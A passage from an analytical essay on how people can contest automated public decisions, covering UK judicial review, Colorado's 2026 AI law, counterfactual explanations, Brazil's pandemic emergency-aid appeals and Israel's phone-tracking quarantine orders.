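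The duty is useful because it applies to the decisions that Article 22C leaves out. It could also support a rule-level challenge, because if an authority never checked whether its tool was reliable, that failure affects every case it decided with the tool.

But it is a weak remedy for one refused applicant. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, so showing that further checks would have been sensible is not enough. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard is adequate for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at stake. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because what a rational decision requires depends on the circumstances. In 2023, *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* noted that courts had not yet applied administrative law principles to automation bias,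 so there was little case law to settle the question.

The applicant also has to go to court, and winning normally leads to a new decision rather than the benefit itself. The *Tameside* duty usefully requires officials to take reasonable steps to inform themselves, but it does not give applicants a right to contest, because the authority need not tell them about the system or hear their objections to it.

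### Colorado's law, which applies even when a person decides

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* became law in May 2026 and applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 law on AI that never took effect. Its central test is whether a system "materially influences" a decision. A system does so if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring people or recommending what to do with them. People keep their rights even if an official makes the final decision, so the applicant in Bristol would be better protected under this test than under Article 22C.

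For decisions that the law covers, the process has three stages.

1. Before using the system, the organisation gives notice. A prominent public notice near the place or web page where people apply is enough.
2. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain the person's rights and how to request more information, such as the sources of the personal data.
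3. On request, the person gets instructions for correcting inaccurate data and an opportunity for "meaningful human review".

The definition of that review requires the reviewer to have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also know the system's limitations and the principal factors behind its output. None of the policies in Green's survey that called for meaningful oversight defined it this precisely.

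The right to such a review is weaker than the definition suggests. Organisations must provide one only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a test poorly suited to a benefits office, and the law sets no deadline. People can correct personal data but not opinions, predictions or scores. A claimant could therefore correct a wrong income figure, but a risk score calculated from accurate records would stand unless a reviewer disregarded it. Organisations can withhold trade secrets if they tell the person they are doing so. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Individuals cannot sue under it, although they keep their rights under other laws.

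It is unclear how much the law will affect public decisions. It expressly covers essential government services and public benefits, but its duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado", and the text does not specify whether that includes public agencies. It also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so a claimant whom a system flags for possible fraud may get no notice or review. Parents in the Colorado child protection trial would probably gain nothing either, because an investigation is not a service they are seeking.

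The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the first draft, released in August 2026, set standards for material influence, disclosures after a refusal and human review. A revised draft followed on 6 October, and a public hearing on 26 October. Business groups objected to the timetable. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that final rules would appear only shortly before the law starts, and asked for at least twelve months to comply. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations wanted stronger rules.

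The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that a court challenge by the AI company xAI could also delay the law. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the revised draft, master's student Kerry Thornhill points out that telling rejected job applicants that the employer considered "employment information" gives them nothing to investigate. If they learn that the record showed four months of relevant experience and the employer required twelve, they can question the record, the requirement or how the employer applied it. Thornhill asks for reasons specific to the decision and for protection from avoidable harm while a review is pending.

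### What a counterfactual explanation reveals and hides

Counterfactual explanations are specific in this way, and the Court of Justice has suggested something like them. An invented example shows how far they help. Ana applies for a housing benefit open to people with a monthly income of up to 1,200. The agency's record lists her income as 1,250, so the system refuses her. The agency tells her only that she would have qualified with an income of 1,150, without sending her the record or the limit.

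This tells her that income was the only obstacle in her file, because the agency changed only that figure. She can also work out that the limit is at least 1,150. But programs that generate counterfactuals often produce a close alternative rather than the closest one, as Freiesleben and colleagues note, and here that means she cannot tell that the limit is 1,200.

Suppose the record is wrong and Ana really earns 1,180, which means she qualifies. When she compares her payslip with the letter, she sees that she earns 30 more than the figure in it, concludes that the refusal was right and gives up. If she earned 1,100, she would have discovered the mistake from the same letter. Whether the explanation reveals a false record thus depends on her true income. If the agency had shown her the record, as Huang and Grote recommend, she would have noticed the error in both cases.

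Suppose that 1,250 did reach Ana's bank account, but 80 of it was a refund of travel costs, which the benefit's rules do not count as income. Her countable income is 1,170, so she should have the benefit. Even seeing the record might not help her, because it matches her bank statement. She would need the rule about refunds and a breakdown of what the program counted. The counterfactual is still true, because it describes how the program behaves, not how the law required it to behave.

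The limit itself may also be unjust, even if the agency has Ana's income right and applies its rules correctly. For example, the limit may have stayed at 1,200 for ten years while rents doubled. Asking what the decision would be with a different income can't reveal this, because every answer assumes the same limit. To argue against the limit, Ana would need to know how the agency chose it and how many people in need it excludes, and her file contains neither.

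The letter could even harm Ana by leading her to cut her hours and give up 100 a month in wages. Giving up 50 would be enough if the record is right, and she need not give up anything if it is wrong. She would do better to also request her data under Article 15 of the GDPR, which she can do whether or not an official took part in the decision.

### Why explanations alone rarely overturn a decision

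A better-chosen number would have helped Ana, but Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the weakness is more general. People judge explanations by rules of thumb, such as that two very similar applicants should get the same result. A counterfactual can conflict with this rule by showing that a nearly identical applicant would have succeeded. Sometimes the difference is justified, as when a lender accepts an 18-year-old and rejects a 17-year-old. Even when it isn't, the conflict proves only that one of the two results is wrong, and the mistake may be the imaginary applicant's approval rather than the real applicant's refusal.

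They prove similar limits for two other common techniques. LIME estimates how much each fact about a person raises or lowers the result, and Anchors looks for a set of facts that nearly always leads to the same result. Both can reveal an error in some case similar to the person's. Since most models make some errors, finding one gives an agency little reason to reverse a particular decision.

Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals that involve a forbidden factor. An employer has a lot to answer for if it would have interviewed a rejected applicant had they been white, even if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have secured the interview. They also discuss Kyle Behm, a jobseeker with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. A counterfactual showing that a better test result would have got him an interview would help, but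 he would still have to show that his illness lowered the result and had little bearing on the job.

This disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Huang and Grote ask only what should start a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should reverse a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues also set aside most complaints about discrimination.

Both papers leave the applicant with a search problem. Huang and Grote imagine a system that would still reject someone if only their race or only their sex were different, but would accept them if both were. To rule out discrimination, someone has to check the combinations of factors, and their number roughly doubles with each added factor, so ten factors give more than a thousand combinations.

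Some errors also take expert knowledge to recognise. In another of their examples, a hospital's model gives Yaojun, a vegan, a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that his risk would have been low if he ate meat. The model has learned that vegan diets are often low in iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern does not fit him. To recognise the error from the explanation, he has to connect diet, iron, fatigue and his diagnosis. A case worker of the kind Huang and Grote propose could help him, but he could query the model only a limited number of times, because enough answers would let someone reconstruct it or infer private information from it.

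### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as grounds for reversing a decision, and a person needs different things to use each kind.

Wrong data is the most straightforward ground for contesting a decision. If Ana proves that she earns 1,180 and the system then approves her, the agency has to reverse its decision or admit that it does not trust its own system. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to see their data and try out other values. With that access, Ana could have entered her real income and seen the result change before she wrote any letters.

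Disagreement between models applies to systems that developers fit to past records. Many choices in this process are arbitrary, such as the random number that starts the training. Suppose an agency repeats the process a hundred times and gets a hundred models of similar accuracy, of which 30 would approve an applicant and 70 would refuse. If the applicant's data are correct, either 30 or 70 of the models must be wrong about what those data warrant. The chance that a model from this process gets the case wrong is therefore at least 30 percent. In general, the minimum is the smaller of the two shares:

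*chance of error* ≥ min(*share approving*, *share refusing*)

The smaller share cannot exceed one half, so this figure alone cannot show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. It is a good reason to send a case to a reviewer, but a weaker one to reverse the decision. It does not help Ana, whose refusal came from a written limit, but it would matter to a parent with a child protection score near the cut-off.

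Facts the system leaves out can matter even if its data are right and its model is sound. If software flags a student for cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues show that an ideal predictor with more facts makes, on average, no more mistakes than one with fewer, so an agency that wants correct decisions has reason to listen. But the system cannot weigh the new facts, so the student has to persuade a person, who may lack the discretion to act on them. An official who believes that Ana's rent leaves her without food may still have no power to ignore the 1,200 limit.

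Freiesleben and colleagues argue that Europeans may already have rights to all of this evidence. The right to express a point of view in Article 22 would cover new facts, and the right to an explanation could include trying out other values and learning how far models disagree. Under the GDPR's preamble, organisations should also correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. This is a generous reading, and much of it depends on Article 22 applying. If an official plays a meaningful part in the decision, people could lose the right to this evidence along with the right to contest. Training many models and answering every submission would also be expensive, and companies would worry about revealing their secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that it is questionable whether an organisation should automate its decisions if it cannot afford to support the people who contest them.

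*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 19 countries, which allow a rough test of how much evidence about a system helps people contest its decisions. Among the resolved cases, people who had obtained at least some evidence about how the system behaved won 101 of 109, while those who had obtained none won 1 of 11. Stewart counts a settlement of at least $50,000 as a win.

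As Stewart acknowledges, this large gap probably exaggerates the effect of access, because stronger cases are more likely to obtain evidence and reach a result. The coding adds to the exaggeration because, in borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the people suing could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which is itself a sign of a strong case. One researcher did all the coding, and 17 of the 28 cases without access were still unresolved. The results fit the argument that people need evidence as well as reasons, but they don't show how many more people would win if they had that evidence.

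In six cases about online platforms, the people suing lost even though the courts fully examined the algorithms, because American law shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post. Stewart therefore treats access to evidence and a law that recognises the complaint as separate hurdles. Ana faces the second if she objects to the limit, since a complete printout of her file would not make an unjust limit unlawful.

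Some of the most useful evidence comes from comparing decisions about many people. In 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission won a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose hiring software had filtered out older applicants. The commission could show this because it had the results for many applicants and could compare them by age. A rejected applicant could not have made that comparison from an explanation of their own decision, however complete.

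## Emergency cash aid in Brazil, where an appeal meant running the check again

In Europe and Colorado, the usual legal remedy for an automated refusal is to have a person review the case. In 2020, Brazil had to decide within weeks who would receive emergency cash aid during the pandemic. Many of the people it refused could appeal by pressing a button in an app. A computer then repeated the same check with the next month's records, and no official looked at the case.

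### How the money reached 68 million people

Brazil's president approved the law creating the Auxílio Emergencial, or emergency aid, on 1 April 2020. The program paid 600 reais a month to adults with a low household income and no formal job, and twice that to single mothers. The law provided for three payments, which the government extended to five. It then made smaller payments until October 2021, with a break at the start of that year.

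According to *Emergency Aid in Brazil* (Tavares, Fonteles and colleagues, 2022), 68.3 million people were eligible in 2020. Almost all of them came from three groups:

- 19.5 million people already received Bolsa Família, Brazil's main cash benefit, and got the aid automatically.
- 10.5 million others were in the Single Registry, a database of low-income families that municipalities compile. They also got it automatically.
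- 38.2 million applied through an app or website run by the state bank Caixa, which the government set up for people outside the registry.

Dataprev, a state-owned technology company, checked everyone against government databases on matters such as jobs, pensions, taxes and deaths. The Ministry of Citizenship, which ran the programme, listed 34 databases for the 2021 payments. *Serviços eletrônicos de governo, datafication e data justice* (Vargas and Macadar, 2025), which draws partly on interviews with 12 officials, describes the system as a set of fixed rules without machine learning. For example, an applicant failed the employment criterion if a database showed that they had a formal job.

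The system was fast. The federal audit court, Tribunal de Contas da União, counted 50.2 million recipients in April 2020 alone. Within 30 days the app had collected details of 72.5 million applicants and relatives, nearly as many as the Single Registry had collected since 2001. Including recipients' families, the aid reached more than half the population in 2020. Research that Tavares and colleagues cite suggests that the early payments raised the incomes of the poorest Brazilians.

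### What a refused applicant could do

The Ministério da Cidadania explained the 2020 procedure in a guide, *Fluxo de contestações e novas solicitações do Auxílio Emergencial*. The procedure worked as follows for people who had applied through the app.

1. The app showed the reason for the refusal, such as "citizen has formal employment". Dataprev's website showed the criterion that the applicant had failed.
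2. Applicants who had made a mistake in the form could apply again. Those who thought the government's information was wrong or out of date could appeal. They could do each only once, and anyone who appealed first lost the chance to apply again.
3. To appeal, the applicant pressed a button, clicked through some screens and ticked a declaration. There was no way to add an explanation or a document.
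4. Dataprev waited for the monthly update of its databases and repeated the check, which could take up to 40 days.
5. If the applicant still failed, Dataprev checked once more the following month.

In 2021 the appeal worked in much the same way. People had ten days to press a "Dispute Analysis" button on the website where they saw their result. Dataprev ran a new check the following month, and anyone who passed also received the payments they had missed. Tavares and colleagues stress that no human took part in either the original decision or the new one.

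The applicant therefore learned which criterion was the problem, which is more than the families in Allegheny County could learn about their scores. But the message did not necessarily identify the faulty entry. For example, someone told that they held elected office might not know which office the government meant.

The app offered no appeal for some refusals, including those of people listed as public employees only in an annual employment database from 2018. The ministry explained that this database had no monthly update, so a new check would give the same answer. This is logical if an appeal can only be a new check, but it left people who were refused because of some of the oldest records unable to appeal in the app.

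### Why old records defeat this kind of appeal

Rosa, an invented example, was a waitress until the restaurant where she worked closed in March 2020. The owner never reported her dismissal, so the national employment register still lists her as employed. Dataprev refuses her application because the register shows a formal job. She appeals, and a month later Dataprev checks the register again. The entry is the same because the owner, the only person who would normally correct it, has gone out of business. Rosa has a dismissal letter that would prove she lost her job, but the app cannot accept it.

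An appeal that reuses the disputed data can succeed only if somebody corrects the data in the meantime. If Rosa's employer had just been late in reporting the dismissal, the second check would have worked. But the appeal gives applicants no way to correct the record themselves, so it fails if nobody else does.

Mistakes like the one in Rosa's record mattered a great deal. Conselho Nacional de Justiça (2021), the council that oversees Brazil's courts, reports a preliminary ministry estimate that almost half of refusals involved a formal employment link. A federal judge it quotes believed outdated entries in the national register were the main cause of refusals in the cases she saw. Other people's family situations had changed, but the Single Registry did not show it. Updating their entry would not have helped them get the aid, because the Ministério da Cidadania, in its guide, told people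 refused on the basis of the registry to apply through the app instead.

Repeating the check still helped many people. The courts' council later arranged for Dataprev to recheck people who had sued over a refusal. By March 2021, Dataprev had rechecked more than 170,000 of them and found about 75,000 eligible. Correcting refusals caused by late records this way takes little effort, and an agency could run a new check without waiting for anyone to complain. The other 95,000 or so, whether or not they were entitled to the aid, still needed a judge or another official to consider information missing from the databases.

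One official told Vargas and Macadar that the government had neglected ways to contest its data. The official believed that public bodies commonly assume their records are right and leave citizens to prove otherwise. The app did not even let citizens submit proof.

### A channel that accepted documents

The government opened another route in June 2020, after the ministry reached an agreement with the Federal Public Defender's Office, which provides free lawyers to people who cannot afford one. Under an ordinance of 19 June, people could take documents to a defender and have a refusal reconsidered without going to court. Rosa could have shown her dismissal letter or, because the restaurant had closed, its company registration number. People listed as dead in the databases could prove they were alive by signing a declaration in front of a defender or sending a photograph of themselves holding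 an identity document.

This channel also covered refusals that the app treated as final. Defenders got access to a Dataprev system with more detail about each refusal. It is less clear how much human review followed. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça says defenders checked whether the documents answered the reason for refusal and entered the result for the ministry to approve. Tavares and colleagues say the system then processed these cases automatically. Either way, a person could look at the evidence before the system produced a new answer.

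By July 2021 this channel had led to first-round payments for only 6,482 people, according to the Tribunal de Contas da União, and to none for the 2021 aid. The count leaves out some Bolsa Família recipients, but it is still far smaller than the 2.4 million appeals people made between April and October 2020.

Others went to court, where a judge could consider documents and order payment. The federal courts covering six north-eastern states let people file a claim online without a lawyer. But an ordinary case in the federal small-claims courts took an average of one year and nine months, longer than the aid programme lasted, so the courts' council organised the weekly exchange of data with Dataprev. If a new check showed that a claimant was eligible, the court could close the case without a full ruling.

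### What the court figures show

In 2021 the defender's office said the government had refused more than 80 million people. The office had opened over 160,000 legal-aid cases, or about one for every 500 refusals.

The figure of 80 million seems to include many people in families that received the aid. Dataprev's totals for December 2020, which Conselho Nacional de Justiça reprints, show about 79 million people without a payment of their own. About 51 million of them, including almost 25 million children, were in families where someone else was paid. The other 28 million were in families that received nothing. Even compared with this smaller group, there was only one legal-aid case for about every 175 people.

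The courts in the six north-eastern states decided 12,923 cases on their merits in 2020. Tavares and colleagues report that claimants won 6,432, or just under half. This makes the government look more successful than it was, because many other claimants got at least part of what they wanted. The council's report gives the full results:

| Result | Cases |
|---|---:|
| Claimant won in full | 6,432 |
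| Government accepted the claim | 1,696 |
| Claimant won in part | 1,544 |
| Parties settled | 562 |
| Claimant lost | 2,686 |
| Other | 3 |

Claimants therefore gained something in 10,234 cases, or 79 percent. In Brazil's other four federal court regions, the share was between 73 and 85 percent. The courts closed another 4,062 cases in the north-eastern region without deciding the merits, and some of these claimants may have received the aid after a new check.

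These results show that Dataprev's checks wrongly excluded thousands of people, and that an independent reviewer could often identify the error. They don't show that 79 percent of all refusals were wrong, because people with a strong case and good documents are more likely to sue. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong. If 10 of those 50 people sue, and only 3 of the 950 who were rightly refused do so, claimants will win 10 of 13 cases, a success rate of 77 percent, even though 95 percent of the refusals were correct.

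The court figures are also poor evidence about people who never sued. Someone living on the street without documents may have had an excellent claim but no way to bring it. To estimate how often refusals were wrong, the government would have had to investigate a random sample of them.

Even successful claimants often waited a long time. Of the 84,037 people who had received first-round aid through court rulings by July 2021, more than a third got it in February 2021 or later, according to figures from the Tribunal de Contas da União. The average payment was about 3,100 reais, roughly five months of aid at once.

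A wrong refusal could also affect later aid. The 2021 payments went only to people who had been eligible in December 2020, who had since won a challenge, or whose cases the ministry had reopened on its own initiative. Someone like Rosa who gave up after the first refusal could lose the 2021 payments because of the same entry.

### Changing the rule instead of one result

The individual lawsuits did not change the programme's rules. In the state of Alagoas, federal defenders and prosecutors challenged those rules in a public civil action, a lawsuit that public bodies can bring on behalf of a large group.

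One rule they challenged excluded people if the national register showed a job or income in the previous three months. A worker who had lost her job in March could fail this test even if the register was up to date. The judge thought it reasonable to exclude people who currently had a job, but not those who had recently lost one, because the aid was meant for people whose income had suddenly disappeared. The court ordered the government, Caixa and Dataprev to stop applying the three-month condition. It was also receptive to a request to use updated election data, so that people elected only as alternates would not lose the aid by being treated as serving politicians.

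A ruling like this can help people who don't know they have a claim, can't find a lawyer or have already given up. But the Alagoas order came from a first-level court, and higher courts can suspend such orders.

Applicants needed a taxpayer number in good standing, and many Indigenous people had to leave remote villages to put theirs in order. The state of Pará argued that the federal government had added this requirement by decree without a basis in law, and won an order suspending it. The Superior Court of Justice then blocked the order because changing Dataprev's platform would delay payments, so the need for speed, which had justified automating the aid, also kept the requirement in place.

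Congress could also change a rule, but the change might not take effect in time. Some single mothers could not get the double payment because a former partner had already listed their children in his application. Caixa publicised a complaints procedure in May 2020. In June 2021 Congress passed a law that gave the mother's application priority even if she had applied later. In September, the ministry told the Tribunal de Contas da União that it was still waiting for the budget to put the law into effect, and the aid ended the following month.

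### People who could not appeal

To appeal, a refused applicant needed a phone, an internet connection and the right documents. In 2018, a quarter of Brazilians aged ten or over did not use the internet. Nearly 3 million people had no birth certificate, which they needed to get an identity card or taxpayer number. Without these, they could not apply, so they had no refusal to contest.

In June 2020 the government began letting people apply in person at post offices, but applications closed on 2 July, a period that three federal judges criticised at the time as too short. The courts' council also helped set up a pilot project in São Paulo to get documents for homeless people. In its December figures, Dataprev counted only 11,312 recipients who had applied through the post office. An official who spoke to Vargas and Macadar suspected that the most vulnerable people had grown tired of asking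 the state for help, or no longer believed in it.

Getting legal help was also hard. The defender's office served only 32 percent of Brazil's municipalities and had 467 lawyers for first-level cases. It told people elsewhere that it could not take their cases. Larger towns are more likely to have an office, so the share of people without access was probably smaller than 68 percent, but poor people in remote places had the least help. The courts' online form reduced the need for a lawyer, but people still needed internet access to use it.

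### What the auditors found

Auditors also found errors in people's favour. The Tribunal de Contas da União estimated that wrongful payments could amount to 45.7 billion reais, even after cancellations. The government had spent about 330 billion reais on the aid by July 2021. The auditors made the estimate by comparing payments with a household survey, so it does not identify who was paid wrongly.

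The most common problems concerned families. The law limited the aid to two people per family, which gave relatives a reason to apply as if they lived alone. About 60 percent of the families that received the first payment through the app had declared only one member, compared with 12 percent of households in the 2010 census. The difference does not measure fraud, since young informal workers may live alone more often than other people and some applicants may have misunderstood the form. But the app required no documents, and the government had no reliable database of who lived with whom.

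The system was therefore stricter about facts the government had recorded badly than about facts it could not check. Dataprev would often accept an applicant's statement that she lived alone because it had no record to compare with her answer. But if she said that she had lost her job and an old record still showed her as employed, Dataprev relied on the record.

The auditors also looked at people who should have received the aid but didn't. In their sixth report, they criticise the decision to close applications permanently on 2 July 2020 while extending payments into 2021. Someone who lost a job in August could not apply, and a recipient who found work in November and lost it in January could not get the aid again. Employers dismissed about 7.1 million formal workers in the second half of 2020. Some will have found other jobs or received unemployment insurance, but Bolsa Família admitted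 almost nobody new in those months.

Tavares and colleagues argue that the press and the auditors paid too much attention to fraud and too little to whether the aid reached people in need. They also found no record that citizens had helped design or monitor the system. Informal workers could have warned the government early that dismissals often go unreported, or that the three-month rule would exclude people who had just lost their jobs.

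### Could the government have reviewed appeals without losing speed?

The officials whom Vargas and Macadar interviewed described enormous pressure to pay quickly and without face-to-face contact. Agencies that had long resisted sharing data soon agreed to do so. One interviewee said that Dataprev had raised the question of later disputes from the first discussions. The researchers did not interview applicants, and most of the officials came from the ministry, so the study is better evidence of the pressures on the government than of applicants' experience of appealing.

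Speed is a convincing reason to automate the first decision but a weaker reason to automate the appeal, because by then most recipients had their money and far fewer cases remained. If an official had spent 20 minutes on each of the 2.4 million appeals in 2020, the work would have required about 800 full-time staff for six months. That is a large team, but small for a programme that paid 68 million people. The estimate is probably too low, since some cases would have taken longer and more people would have appealed if they had expected someone to read their documents.

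The government could also have paid people while they waited. One month of basic aid for everyone who appealed would have cost about 1.4 billion reais, or 3 percent of the auditors' estimate of wrongful payments. Automatic payment would have encouraged appeals from people who did not qualify, but the government could have limited this by paying only those who sent a document that contradicted the record, such as Rosa's dismissal letter. Public defenders were already accepting such documents from June 2020.

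## Pandemic quarantine orders from phone data in Israel and health codes in China

In 2020 Israel's Health Ministry ordered hundreds of thousands of people to stay at home because phone records suggested they had been near someone with COVID-19. An appeal against a quarantine order is less useful the longer it takes, whereas Brazilians who won a late appeal could still receive the payments they had missed. The ministry's call centres accepted a person's own account as evidence if the person could get through, while Brazil's app only repeated the same check.

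### From a phone's location to a text message

The phone data came from Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, whose usual work is preventing terrorism and espionage. Brookings' *How Israel's COVID-19 mass surveillance operation works* describes a classified database, known as "the Tool", that had existed for 18 years. For everyone who uses a phone in Israel, it holds the phone's locations and records of who called or texted whom, but not the content of the calls or texts.

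The State Comptroller of Israel, the country's public auditor, examined the programme in the summer of 2020. *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies* and the full audit in Hebrew describe the process.

1. After a positive test, the ministry sent Shin Bet the patient's name, identity number, phone number and date of diagnosis.
2. Shin Bet ran a largely automated search for people who had been within two metres of the patient for at least 15 minutes during the previous 14 days. It left out close relatives, on the assumption that they would isolate anyway.
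3. Shin Bet returned a spreadsheet with each contact's name, date of birth and phone number, the time of the last contact and the date on which quarantine would end.
4. The ministry sent the text messages. By the summer it typically did so within five hours of receiving the spreadsheet.

In July the message gave the date and hour of the supposed contact and ordered the recipient to isolate immediately until a stated date. It attributed the finding to a "technological epidemiological investigation", and only the word "technological" hinted at phone tracking. It did not name the patient, because the law forbade the ministry to do so, but it included a phone number for questions and appeals. The message also presented an estimate as a fact, and the State Comptroller advised the ministry to reword it to reflect the findings more precisely.

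### Why location data misjudge contact

Location data can place two phones in the same building without showing whether their owners were two metres apart, and it cannot show whether they wore masks. Before the programme began, ministry officials said they needed accuracy of two metres, and that data including people who had not been near the patient would not help. Shin Bet's methods could not achieve that accuracy. According to Israel Hayom (2020), officials acknowledged in August 2020 a "vertical blind-spot", which meant that a patient in a tall building could lead to quarantine orders for people on the floors above and below.

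Other errors came from patients' records. From July to September the ministry sent Shin Bet the records of 205,841 patients, 23 percent of which had no phone number. Clinics had collected the numbers to deliver test results, so a number could belong to someone else, such as a relative or doctor. One patient had apparently given the number of the manager of the institution where he was staying. Shin Bet traced the wrong phone, and the ministry later cancelled about 44 quarantine orders.

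The people in that case could hardly have discovered the mistake themselves. They may well have been near the manager at the stated time, so checking their diaries would have confirmed the message. Only officials could see that Shin Bet had searched for the wrong phone.

### Who decided appeals, and on what evidence

According to the State Comptroller, the government decisions that authorised the tracking in spring 2020 already directed objections to the Health Ministry. The ministry seems to have had little capacity to handle them. In April the Israeli Ministry of Health (2020) reported to parliament that it had given one more call-centre worker access to the data needed to handle enquiries, because demand was growing. Shin Bet identified almost 150,000 contacts before the first round of tracking ended in June.

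Tracking resumed on 1 July, and later that month parliament spelled out a right to appeal. Under the Knesset's authorisation law (2020), anyone who received a message could ask the ministry to re-examine the data behind it. The ministry had to consider the person's statement about where they had been and whether they had been in close contact with a patient. It could also ask Shin Bet to run the search again. If the ministry rejected an appeal, it had to give reasons within 24 hours of receiving the appeal.

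The call centres were overwhelmed before that law passed. In the first week of July the ministry told 70,949 people to isolate. Agmon (2020), a legal adviser at the ministry, wrote in the first weekly report to parliament that callers faced long waits as a result and some calls cut off. A specialist team that handled appeals received 2,741 direct enquiries but entered only the 1,127 most urgent into its system. It released 694 people from isolation, rejected 75 appeals and still had 389 under way. The ministry brought in soldiers from the Home Front Command to answer calls.

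Because people were struggling to appeal, the ministry also waited three days before putting people who had not reported their isolation on a list it shared with the police. They still had to stay at home meanwhile, but the delay gave them a chance to correct a mistake before the police had their names.

By August the appeals line was handling far more cases. It received 22,554 calls in one week, and the ministry released more than half of the callers from quarantine, according to Israel Hayom's *Some rabbis are not cooperating with health directives* (2020). An appeal could still take several days, and callers had to stay in quarantine while they waited.

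Most successful appeals depended on the caller's word. Shin Bet staff told the auditors that the ministry accepted about half of appeals, nearly all because people said they had followed distancing rules. For example, the ministry would release someone who declared that they had stayed two metres from the patient and that both had worn masks. Between 1 July and 19 August, it sent Shin Bet only 528 appeals, from people who disputed having been near the patient at all.

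This was a reasonable way to fill a gap in the evidence, since the caller knew about masks and distance, which the database did not record. But anyone who wanted to leave home had a reason to give the answer that would release them, and the ministry could not easily check it. Shin Bet's deputy head complained that many people were getting out of quarantine without any data to support their release. He also said it was hard to run an effective appeal system without either revealing Shin Bet's methods or doing laborious investigations.

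Callers who disputed the data itself could be worse off. Israel National News reported the case of a woman whose diary showed no possible contact with the patient at the stated time. The ministry rejected her appeals. A friend who worked on the tracing programme then found that the order was a mistake, most likely made because the woman had contacted the patient on WhatsApp. Most people don't know anyone in Shin Bet, whose procedure was secret by law.

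### How many orders were wrong?

Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz report in *Evaluating the Efficiency of Contact Tracing Technologies* that from July to early September 2020, the ministry ordered 486,622 people into quarantine on the basis of Shin Bet's tracking alone. They infer from accepted appeals that between 17 and 24 percent of the tracking results were false positives, depending on the week when the ministry published its data. Over the whole period, those rates would mean between 83,000 and 117,000 unnecessary quarantines.

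The lower rate matches figures that Ayelet Grinbaum, a ministry official, gave a parliamentary committee. According to The Jerusalem Post's *12,000 Israelis mistakenly quarantined by Shin Bet's tracking system*, about a third of the 70,949 people who received messages in the first week of July appealed. The ministry accepted 54 percent of these appeals and released close to 12,000 people from quarantine. That is about 17 percent of everyone who received a message.

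That calculation counts every order that nobody appealed against as correct. But some people will have failed to get through, or decided that arguing was not worth the trouble. If 12,000 is 54 percent of the appeals, about 22,200 people appealed and 48,700 did not. The overall error rate then depends on *q*, the share of those 48,700 who should not have received an order:

*error rate* = (12,000 + *q* × 48,700) ÷ 70,949

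| Share of non-appellants wrongly ordered (*q*) | Wrong orders | Error rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 12,000 | 17% |
| 10% | 16,900 | 24% |
| 25% | 24,200 | 34% |
| 54% | 38,300 | 54% |

The last row is based on the assumption that people who did not appeal were as likely to have a good case as those who did. This is unlikely, because someone who remembers spending an hour beside a coughing colleague has little reason to appeal. The true value of *q* is probably between the extremes. As with Brazil's refusals, finding it would require investigating a random sample.

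Even 17 percent is not a firm minimum, because an accepted appeal did not prove that the order was wrong. Some callers may have misremembered the distance or lied about it. Others had been within two metres but wore a mask. In those cases Shin Bet had correctly identified a close contact, and the ministry judged the risk acceptable. If a third of the accepted appeals were like these, the figure in the first row of the table would fall to 11 percent.

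Israel National News reported that nearly 50,000 people won release on appeal in July, or 12 percent of the 415,767 people who had to quarantine that month for any reason. If all of them were among the 246,000 people whom the ministry had ordered to isolate because of phone tracking, 20 percent of that group won release.

Most people who meet a patient do not catch the virus, so a person who stayed healthy had not necessarily been identified as a contact by mistake. Israel's State Comptroller found that about 3.5 percent of the contacts Shin Bet identified from phone data later tested positive, compared with about 24 percent of those investigators found by questioning patients. Part of the gap exists because only the investigators' figures included patients' families, who are more likely to catch the virus, but the Comptroller concluded that this could not explain the whole difference.

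### What a late decision is worth

The quarantine lasted 14 days from exposure, so a person who wins an appeal on day *d* avoids the remaining 14 − *d* days. Because people do not know before calling whether they will win, the third column of this table multiplies those days by the 54 percent success rate from early July.

| Day of decision | Days returned if the appeal succeeds | Average days returned per appeal | Share of a 14-day quarantine returned by a successful appeal |
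|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 12 | 6.5 | 86% |
| 7 | 7 | 3.8 | 50% |
| 12 | 2 | 1.1 | 14% |

A decision on day 2 was rarely possible, because the patient first had to get tested and wait for the result, which took three and a half days on average. The Forward's *Israel employs controversial tracking tool to fight surging COVID* describes Sapir, a Pilates instructor who received her message on a Saturday afternoon in July about a contact between four and five o'clock the previous Saturday. Half of the 14 days had already passed. She contested the order with the ministry. An answer within 24 hours could have spared her six of the remaining seven days, but an answer after five days only two.

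A late message therefore shortened a mistaken quarantine, but it also meant that a successful appeal would save fewer days. Someone with three days left might reasonably decide not to spend one of them waiting on the phone to appeal. This is another reason the number of appeals is a poor guide to the number of mistakes.

In July, Ynet reported that people who said the programme had misidentified them were planning a class action over lost work and income. Compensation could replace lost wages, but not the time spent in quarantine. Suspending an order as soon as someone appealed would have protected more of that time, but it would also have let infected people leave home after appealing by phone. Unlike in Brazil, where wrongly accepting an appeal cost the government money, the same mistake here could make other people ill.

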